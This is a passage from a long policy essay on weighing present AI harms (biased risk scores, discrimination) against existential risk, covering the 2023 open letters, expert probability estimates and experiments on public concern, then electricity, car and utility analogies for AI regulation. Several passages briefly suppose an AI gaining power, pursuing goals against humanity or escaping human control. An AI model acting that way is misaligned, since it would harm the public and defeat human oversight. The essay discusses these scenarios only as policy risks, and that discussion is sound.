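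The argument over COMPAS shows that that last danger is real. ProPublica and Northpointe could both have signed a statement that risk scores should be fair, but they would have disagreed as soon as someone asked which error rates to equalise. Two people who support the same rule can also disagree about whether the next million pounds should pay for auditors or for tests of advanced models.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to connect the subjects themselves. They used Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that does not destroy humanity directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the usual example. They then traced several routes by which existing AI might act as one:

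- Competition over AI could raise tension between nuclear powers, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and tempt developers to cut corners on safety.
- Social media algorithms that promote false or inflammatory posts could weaken a country's response to a pandemic or to climate change.
- Cheap mass surveillance could help a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely.
- Tools built for biological research could help someone design a dangerous virus.

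They judged relations between states the most important, because these affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance affected only one. They called such comparisons highly uncertain, since their diagram shows connections but doesn't estimate how strong they are. They also left out most of AI's possible benefits. Almost anything that makes politics worse could count as a risk factor in this sense, so the method is better at finding links than at ranking them. None of their main routes to existential risk starts from discrimination of the kind found in Broward or the Netherlands. People who want to reduce those harms still need, and can easily give, a justification that doesn't depend on existential risk.

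Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea further after the open letters of 2023 had turned the disagreement into a public quarrel. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, the sudden event that Bostrom and Ord mostly had in mind, from an *accumulative* one. In the second kind, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and loss of trust, gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

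Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, and many societies have lived through long periods of distrust and disruption without collapsing. But the distinction matters for control after identification. That policy would fail in a decisive catastrophe because there would be no time to respond. In an accumulative one, governments would have plenty of time, but each harm might look too small or too familiar to justify strong action, as lead and carbon dioxide from cars did for decades. Governments would need to measure how the harms combine, but the agencies that deal with fraud, privacy and network security usually count them separately.

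## The public quarrel of 2023 and the claim that future risks distract

The two research communities argued mostly in academic journals until March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer paused.

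The letter covered both kinds of risk. It raised the prospect of mass propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and it asked for audits, liability and watermarks on synthetic media. It also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that criticised large language models for absorbing the prejudices in their training text and producing fluent prose without understanding it.

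Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, whose work the letter cited, agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harm to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

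On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but the statement itself did not mention that damage.

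In June the journal Nature argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to race to build one and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. By then the critics had four main arguments for putting present harms first. They said that nobody could reliably estimate the probability of extinction, that talk of extinction served AI companies, that people already being harmed had a prior claim, and that attention to future risks drew attention away from present harms.

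### Probabilities without a track record

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a common way of weighing them. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the product outweighs anything that affects only the present. They add that such figures for advanced AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened, unlike the chance of heads, which anyone can estimate by tossing a coin many times.

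They also suspect that such calculations give too much weight to dangers that are easy to model. It is harder to model how violations of human rights might weaken democracy and leave a society unable to cooperate against a later threat. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals, but concede that empirical research would be needed to show how biased the calculations are.

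Four AI researchers made a related objection in Noema in 2023, comparing the case for prioritising extinction risk with Pascal's wager. Pascal, a seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing was infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning could justify giving up everything else in life.

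This is a good objection to infinite losses, but if a government counts only people now alive, the loss is finite and the probability matters again. The Noema writers themselves rely on a probability when they call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argue that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these without human help. AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and could do without people only in a fully automated economy. These reasons apply much more to extinction than to lesser catastrophes, and the writers accept in the same essay that misuse of less advanced AI could cause mass death.

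Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people managing risks often have only rough and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large trials to draw on, but the engineers' estimate was much closer to the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights.

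Price's principle is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He bases a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to humanity on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He therefore puts the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to ignore the danger. He accepts that the principle could forbid almost anything if every imagined disaster counted, but replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

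The comparison with Challenger has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. The engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold, whereas nobody has built or examined an AI that could kill everyone. The warnings of AI scientists are a good reason to investigate, but they don't provide a number reliable enough to base a budget on.

The available estimates vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. They also asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's and could revise their own. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies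 took no new measures. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this figure is not comparable with the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues say their results summarize what experts believe, not real-world frequencies.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges the high estimates differently, by examining the argument behind them. He disputes two works of that year that treat disaster as almost certain, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on a chain of three claims: that AI will improve itself explosively, that the result will be far more intelligent than people, and that it will have goals that lead it to kill them.

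The three claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.1%. Doubts about each claim are therefore a strong reply to anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. But 0.1% is still 10,000 times Price's limit, and catastrophe could also happen in other ways. An AI that improved gradually might also seek power, and a terrorist could misuse a model that had no goals of its own.

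### Where the next pound should go

Even a reliable probability would not settle how to divide a budget. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, as advising organisations to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. That rule leaves out how much the effort would achieve:

*harm prevented = expected harm × share of it that the effort removes*

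Suppose that over ten years one risk has a 1% chance of killing a million people (an expected loss of 10,000 lives) and another will certainly kill 1,000. A government has £20 million to spend in two blocks of £10 million. The first block spent on either risk does more good than the second, because officials take the most effective measures first.

| | Possible catastrophe | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
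| Expected deaths without further action | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share prevented by the first £10 million | 1% | 20% |
| Lives saved by the first £10 million | 100 | 200 |
| Further share prevented by the second £10 million | 0.9% | 5% |
| Lives saved by the second £10 million | 90 | 50 |

The proportional rule would put about £18 million into preventing the catastrophe, because its expected harm is ten times larger. But the first £10 million saves twice as many lives if the government spends it on the present harm. The next £10 million is better spent on the catastrophe, where it would save 100 lives instead of 50. Splitting the money this way saves 300 lives on average, compared with 250 if it all goes to the present harm and 190 if it all goes to the catastrophe.

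The answer depends on these shares. If the first £10 million removed 3% of the catastrophic risk instead of 1%, it would save 300 lives, and preventing the catastrophe would take priority. For AI, these shares are even harder to estimate than the probabilities. A police force can count wrongful arrests before and after a reform, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety test prevented. Officials who fund only what they can measure will tend to favour present harms, whether or not the money does more good there.

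Without new measures, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical measures in place, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Work on those five would not necessarily be wasted, because the chance of a catastrophe can fall sharply and still be above 10%.

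### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the day the extinction statement appeared, argued that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who use it to gain wealth and power. It argued that the company heads who had signed the statement were well placed to do that, and that the rules they were asking for would strengthen their position. It also argued that their conduct did not match their warning, because anyone who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments.

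A company head could reply that rivals would carry on regardless, which may be true but is also convenient for them to believe.

Müller and Spielkamp explain why extinction is a comfortable subject for a business. If AI stays under control, the warning costs the company nothing, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A discrimination claim or a limit on data collection costs money now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists further benefits. Talk of existential risk makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It lets companies appear to welcome regulation while their current products escape it, and it may lead to expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Critics who make the point about escaping regulation expect rules that are too weak, while those worried about smaller competitors expect rules that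 are too heavy. Both could be right about different rules, so a critic has to explain which effect a particular proposal would have.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most signatories were academics outside industry. Companies also took different sides. Meta's leaders did not sign, and one of the four Noema writers was a vice president at Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that agreements at OpenAI restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which is hard to explain if the company wanted people to worry about extinction instead of its current products.

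If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the claim false. Edison was right that high-voltage wires were killing people, but his self-serving remedy deserved suspicion. The same approach suits AI companies. Independent scientists can test their warnings about dangerous models, while regulators look hardest at whether the rules they propose would protect the public or mainly the companies themselves.

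### The claims of people already harmed

Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Bender and Gebru, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In a letter published by Free Press, an American advocacy group, a coalition made the same complaint on behalf of people who had experienced discrimination, harassment and surveillance. The coalition said that official consultations treated these people's concerns as negligible because they described real dangers "and not science fiction".

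This complaint has a moral theory behind it. A utilitarian adds up benefits and counts everyone's equally. A prioritarian gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and an egalitarian cares how benefits and burdens are shared. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values among researchers who study uncontrollable AI, and prioritarian or egalitarian values among those who study present harms. Müller and Spielkamp go further and argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

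The argument is strongest where the government caused the harm. The Dutch state owed compensation to the parents it had wrongly accused because it had ruined them, and it would have owed them the money even if spending it on pandemic research could have saved more lives. A calculation like the one in the table doesn't account for that kind of debt.

The argument that justice puts present harms first is less persuasive as a rule for dividing all preventive spending. People who might die in a catastrophe have rights too, and many of them are alive now. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues were judging risks up to 2030, so they did not need to count future generations. Poorer people would probably also suffer most in an epidemic or an economic collapse, so a prioritarian has reason to prevent those too. Justice can require a government to repair its own wrongs and protect basic rights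 without requiring it to wait until every present harm has ended before addressing future risks.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither a focus on extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries. Its example is disinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before large language models arrived.

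### How one risk could crowd out another

The Noema essay explains most clearly how a distraction might work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The essay also claims that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not weaken protection against existential risk.

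Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly for anyone to download. Such a rule might prevent a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but it would also stop outsiders from inspecting models and help the largest companies keep their monopolies. This conflict is real, but it also undermines the claimed asymmetry, because a government that protected open release for the sake of transparency and competition would make a dangerous model harder to contain.

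Brauner and Chan reply that present harms and future risks often have the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A health system designed an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. More capable systems with poorly chosen goals could do far more damage. Another shared cause is pressure to release products before anyone has checked them. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions and more money for safety research, all of which could help with both kinds of risk. They concede that the two sometimes need different work; for example, a better measure of medical need would not stop anyone from building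 a weapon.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a law on current AI can also help with future dangers, because legislators can amend it when a new danger appears instead of starting again. A single requirement can also address both present and future harms. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both abusive language and dangerous information. They add that fear of catastrophe may win support for broad regulation from people who care little about privacy.

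New York's laws on overhead wires laid this kind of groundwork before the deaths of 1889, but not every rule does. The city's audit of hiring tools doesn't give it the power to inspect a frontier model or the staff to judge one. People who agree that both kinds of risk matter can also want opposite rules. Tokson and colleagues see it as a benefit that some rules might deter open-source development, while the Noema writers see similar limits as a drawback.

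The claim that talk of future risks distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks it into steps. Talk of extinction may not be why companies have attracted more hype and investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if it did contribute, extra investment would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is likely when people discuss only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

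### What frightening headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

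They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on the existential risks of AI, another on its immediate risks and the third on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. *Capability* was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, *likelihood* was how likely the outcome was to happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed likelihood with impact, so they measured those two separately in the second experiment and all three in the third.

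If future risks distract people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have become less worried about such harms. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed their ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

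| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

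Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is statistically significant. The one negative estimate is for the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. The figures from that experiment imply that the true effect on impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

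The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, both on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was not significant after adjustment. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

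This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five short items and answered questions in the same survey. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas money a finance ministry spends on one danger is not available for another. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

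### Money and legislative time

The experiments measure public concern, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

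There is little sign in the 2023 record that groups working on present harms suddenly lost money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI. In August 2023, after the two open letters, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. DAIR's grant from the same foundation rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on present harms.

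Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for most of the best-known critics and their organisations, also held steady or rose after spring 2023. ChatGPT was increasing interest in almost every AI topic at the time, so neither the grants nor the searches can show what would have happened without the letters. Foundations can also take many months to change their plans.

Governments' actions only partly support the claim that future risks distract from present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with existential danger. Brookings noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, which set bias aside that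 same month, is the clearest case of a public body narrowing its work in favour of severe risks.

Müller and Spielkamp point to the influence of donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about future risks gained access to power, but showing that they displaced work on present harms would require knowing what the donors and the senator's office would have done otherwise. Without AI safety to fund, a donor worried about extinction might have paid for research on pandemics rather than audits of welfare algorithms.

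### More than two camps

Newspapers often presented the quarrel as a fight between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues accept that the two groups have different academic roots and disagree about how likely it is that AI will escape human control. But they argue that individual views vary on many other questions, including whether companies have too much power, whether open models are dangerous and how far anyone can steer a technology. A person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others.

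*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, offers some evidence that their views cluster into two broad outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But this division is over control, not over whether to put present or future harms first. A person who thinks AI is controllable may still fear what a terrorist or a dictator would do with it. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that people wrongly rule it out, and another that they expect it to come from rogue AI instead of slow damage to society.

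The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues also ranked risks from both supposed agendas among the most severe. Their top five were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. An average can look mixed even if half the respondents care only about present harms and half only about future ones, but the statements individuals have signed can show whether the same person worries about both.

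In 2023 more than 250 people signed a statement from FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It called on policymakers to use existing research to protect the public from biased and inaccurate systems. Gebru and Buolamwini signed it, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Alan Chan, who had also signed the extinction statement. A few examples can't establish how common it was to sign both, but at least some people who knew both subjects well saw no contradiction in doing so.

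Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also signed the FAccT statement. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cites her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both need urgent attention. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose letter had started the quarrel, joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in calling for three American policies to address both.

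## Electricity and cars as models for AI policy, 2017 to mid-2026

While researchers argued over which of AI's harms to put first, others argued that governments already knew how to deal with such a technology. The most popular version of that idea began as business advice from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who told a Stanford audience in early 2017 that AI was "the new electricity". He said that electricity had transformed almost every industry a century earlier, and that he found it hard to name one that AI would not transform within several years.

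Ng used the comparison to argue for a policy at a Senate forum on AI's risks in December 2023. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called AI a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, and described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". Because AI has many uses, from tutoring to self-driving cars, he thought governments should regulate particular applications rather than the underlying technology. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* contains differing views, with contributions from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who feared losing control of AI, and from Janet Haven, whose research group Data & Society studies technology's present effects on people.

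In 2024, while opposing California's SB 1047, Ng illustrated the point with an electric motor. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so its maker cannot promise that every use will be safe. This is a good argument about harms that depend on the setting. A chatbot's mistake that does no damage in a bedtime story might kill someone in a prescription.

The argument is weaker when many uses share one fault. Bad wiring could start a fire whatever it powered, so the American wiring code mostly ignored what a circuit was for. Likewise, a flaw that arises in a model's training can reach every product that other companies build on the model. Electricity is therefore a precedent for regulating shared equipment as well as its uses.

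### Gates and the first car crash

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known comparison with cars in his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He pointed out that people did not ban cars after the first crash but adopted speed limits, safety standards, driving licences, drink-driving laws and other rules of the road. He expected governments and companies to deal with fake videos, biased models and lost jobs in the same way.

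Gates accepted that a very advanced AI might one day develop goals that conflicted with humanity's, but thought that planning for this should not come at the expense of more immediate risks. For cyberattacks, he suggested a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites so that countries do not secretly build weapons. So even in this essay, he did not propose treating every danger as governments had treated cars. He reversed his position in 2026.

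His list also lumps together about a century of rules, from Connecticut's speed limit of 1901 to the last states' drink-driving limits in the mid-2000s. It is good evidence that societies can learn to live with a dangerous machine, but it leaves out how many people died before each rule was introduced.

### Regulating effects and waiting for visible dangers

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, had already made a version of the argument in *History's message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings. He accepted Elon Musk's call for public oversight of AI but asked whether it would cover weapons, jobs, privacy or the people who write the algorithms. He compared regulating AI itself to regulating the wind, and advised governments to protect against its effects instead. In his account, American governments had regulated railway rates and the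 safety of railway workers rather than tracks and switches, and fair access to the telegraph rather than its wires.

Wheeler was right that a regulator should begin with the harm it wants to prevent, but the remedy may still involve regulating the equipment. In the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, Congress required trains to have air brakes and automatic couplers because so many railway workers were losing hands or lives while joining carriages. Since the early 1970s the federal government has also set safety standards for the track itself.

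Wheeler acknowledged two weaknesses in his comparison. First, governments could put railways under a single agency, but AI would be used in everything from kitchens to warfare, so almost every part of government would have to learn to oversee it. Second, he doubted that institutions would have as long to adapt to AI as they had with earlier technologies. The mechanical spindle, an early invention of the Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

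Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, made a stronger case for patience in early 2024. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he argued that regulators of steam and electricity had waited until the dangers of specific applications were visible. Productivity rose in the meantime, along with income, leisure and life expectancy. He thought premature AI laws could prevent similar gains, and warned that rivals exaggerate dangers, as Edison did in the battle of the currents.

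The early history does not fit this account well. Britain and New York legislated on electrical safety years before the deaths from electric wires in 1889. Regulators did wait with steam, and boilers on American riverboats exploded for decades before Congress created an effective inspection system in 1852. The inspectors then tested the boilers themselves.

Williamson made a stronger argument when he compared AI with the people who would otherwise do the work. Human decisions are often biased or wrong, so a rule that applies only to machines may push a hospital or a court towards the riskier option. He favours laws that apply regardless of the method used. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, for example, he would have a country pass a surveillance law instead of an AI law.

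Laws that don't mention AI work well when a machine and a person do roughly the same job. They are harder to write when the machine changes the scale of what anyone can do. Legislators who wrote surveillance laws when detectives followed suspects on foot could assume that nobody had enough staff to watch everyone. Legislators today would have to notice that AI had removed that protection before they could write a suitable law that didn't mention AI.

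### Opposite policies from the same history

The rules for today's cars suggest a very different AI policy from those of 1910. In the United States, manufacturers must certify that a new car model meets federal safety standards before selling it. European authorities go further and approve each type of car in advance. Most drivers also need a licence and insurance. Treating AI like a modern car could therefore mean asking developers to meet safety standards before releasing an AI model and to carry insurance against the damage it might do. Standards and licences are both on the list Gates gave when he offered cars as reassurance.

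The comparison with electricity is just as flexible. Ridyard (2026) took it up in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, repeated it. She replied that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. Likening AI to electricity is therefore not, by itself, a reason to leave AI unregulated.

Some writers want to go beyond safety rules and run parts of the AI industry as a public utility. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying the law of networks and utilities where a few companies control something that everyone else needs, such as advanced chips, cloud computing or the leading models. A utility must normally serve all customers on fair terms. For AI, this rule could stop a company that owns a leading model from refusing to supply rivals or charging them more than it charges its own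 products. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that governments could provide some computing services. Wheeler's history supports this idea better than it supports leaving AI alone, because rules on railway rates and telegraph access were early forms of utility regulation.

The case depends on how far AI resembles a power grid. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note that a handful of companies dominate the training of American models and that each model has large upfront costs. The economics of power stations are similar. But there is little need to cap AI prices, because several companies still compete to supply the same customers and, by one estimate the paper cites, better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year.

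Setting AI prices by the old utility formula, which allowed a fixed return on capital, could also do harm by giving companies a reason to build more data centres than they needed, just as it gave electricity companies a reason to overstate the value of their plant. A duty to treat customers equally avoids that problem. Neither rule would make a model safer, because utility commissions dealt mainly with prices and service, while other bodies dealt with fires and shocks.

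### AI as normal technology

The most thorough version of the comparison was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" to group it with powerful inventions such as electricity and the internet, rather than treat it as a new kind of being with its own plans. They mean the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

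Their reason is that a better model does not change the world by itself. They separate *invention*, which creates new AI methods, from *innovation*, which develops products that use those methods. *Adoption* is one person's or company's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use increases, and it may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so rapid invention does not guarantee rapid progress in the others.

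In later talks, Narayanan described the stages slightly differently, dividing the spread of a product into early adoption and a slower period of adaptation. The table combines the examples in Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) with the measures in slides he prepared for the World Bank.

| Stage | Electricity | Writing software with AI | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
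| Methods | The principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Costly chips, researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Testing in real conditions | Trials of how much the product helps people |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replacing steam engines | Programmers trying out agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn | Surveys |
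| Adaptation | Factories rebuilt around the production line | Perhaps each team making its own software | Organisations, training and law | Economic statistics |

The factory is their main historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little when they first replaced that engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they wanted it, which let them arrange the building around the order of the work. They also had to train and manage workers differently. All this took about 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

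Progress slows further where mistakes do harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because each step onto busier roads had to be safe enough to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 cases where statistics were used to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old.

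A more complex tool, made by the health software company Epic, shows why hospitals are cautious. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

These examples support the claim that organisations adopt advanced AI slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. They are less reassuring about harm, because old statistical methods can also do damage. The COMPAS risk score had been in use in Broward County for eight years before anyone published its error rates by race. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with social media. It is clear which company to blame when a self-driving car crashes, but it is hard to show what a recommendation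 algorithm did to a teenager or an election, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Controlling harms after they are identified requires being able to trace them, and calling AI "normal" does not guarantee that.

### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor use *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear weapons policy, for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for building models, and bans on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous abilities to spread despite such policies, and would rather build resilience.

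They doubt that a model can be made impossible to misuse, because harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a chatbot for a persuasive email. The request would look exactly like one from a marketing department, so a developer who blocked it would also block thousands of honest users. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack regardless of who or what wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening orders for dangerous materials, which would also catch an attacker who had never used AI.

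They have several objections to restricting access. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. A market with only a few models would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could affect every product built on it. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access to study the risks.

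"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures would backfire if AI is a normal technology. In that case, AI's most serious effects would probably be inequality, lost jobs, surveillance and the concentration of power, as people and companies used it for their own ends. Restricting AI to a few licensed companies under close government control might help to contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, but it would strengthen the organisations most able to cause those other harms. Open release would have the opposite effects, so the paper concludes that there is no safe compromise on this point.

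They recommend many measures that would help in either case, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and research into how criminals actually use AI. They advise more caution with policies that would make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting open-weight models, and want governments to be ready to change course.

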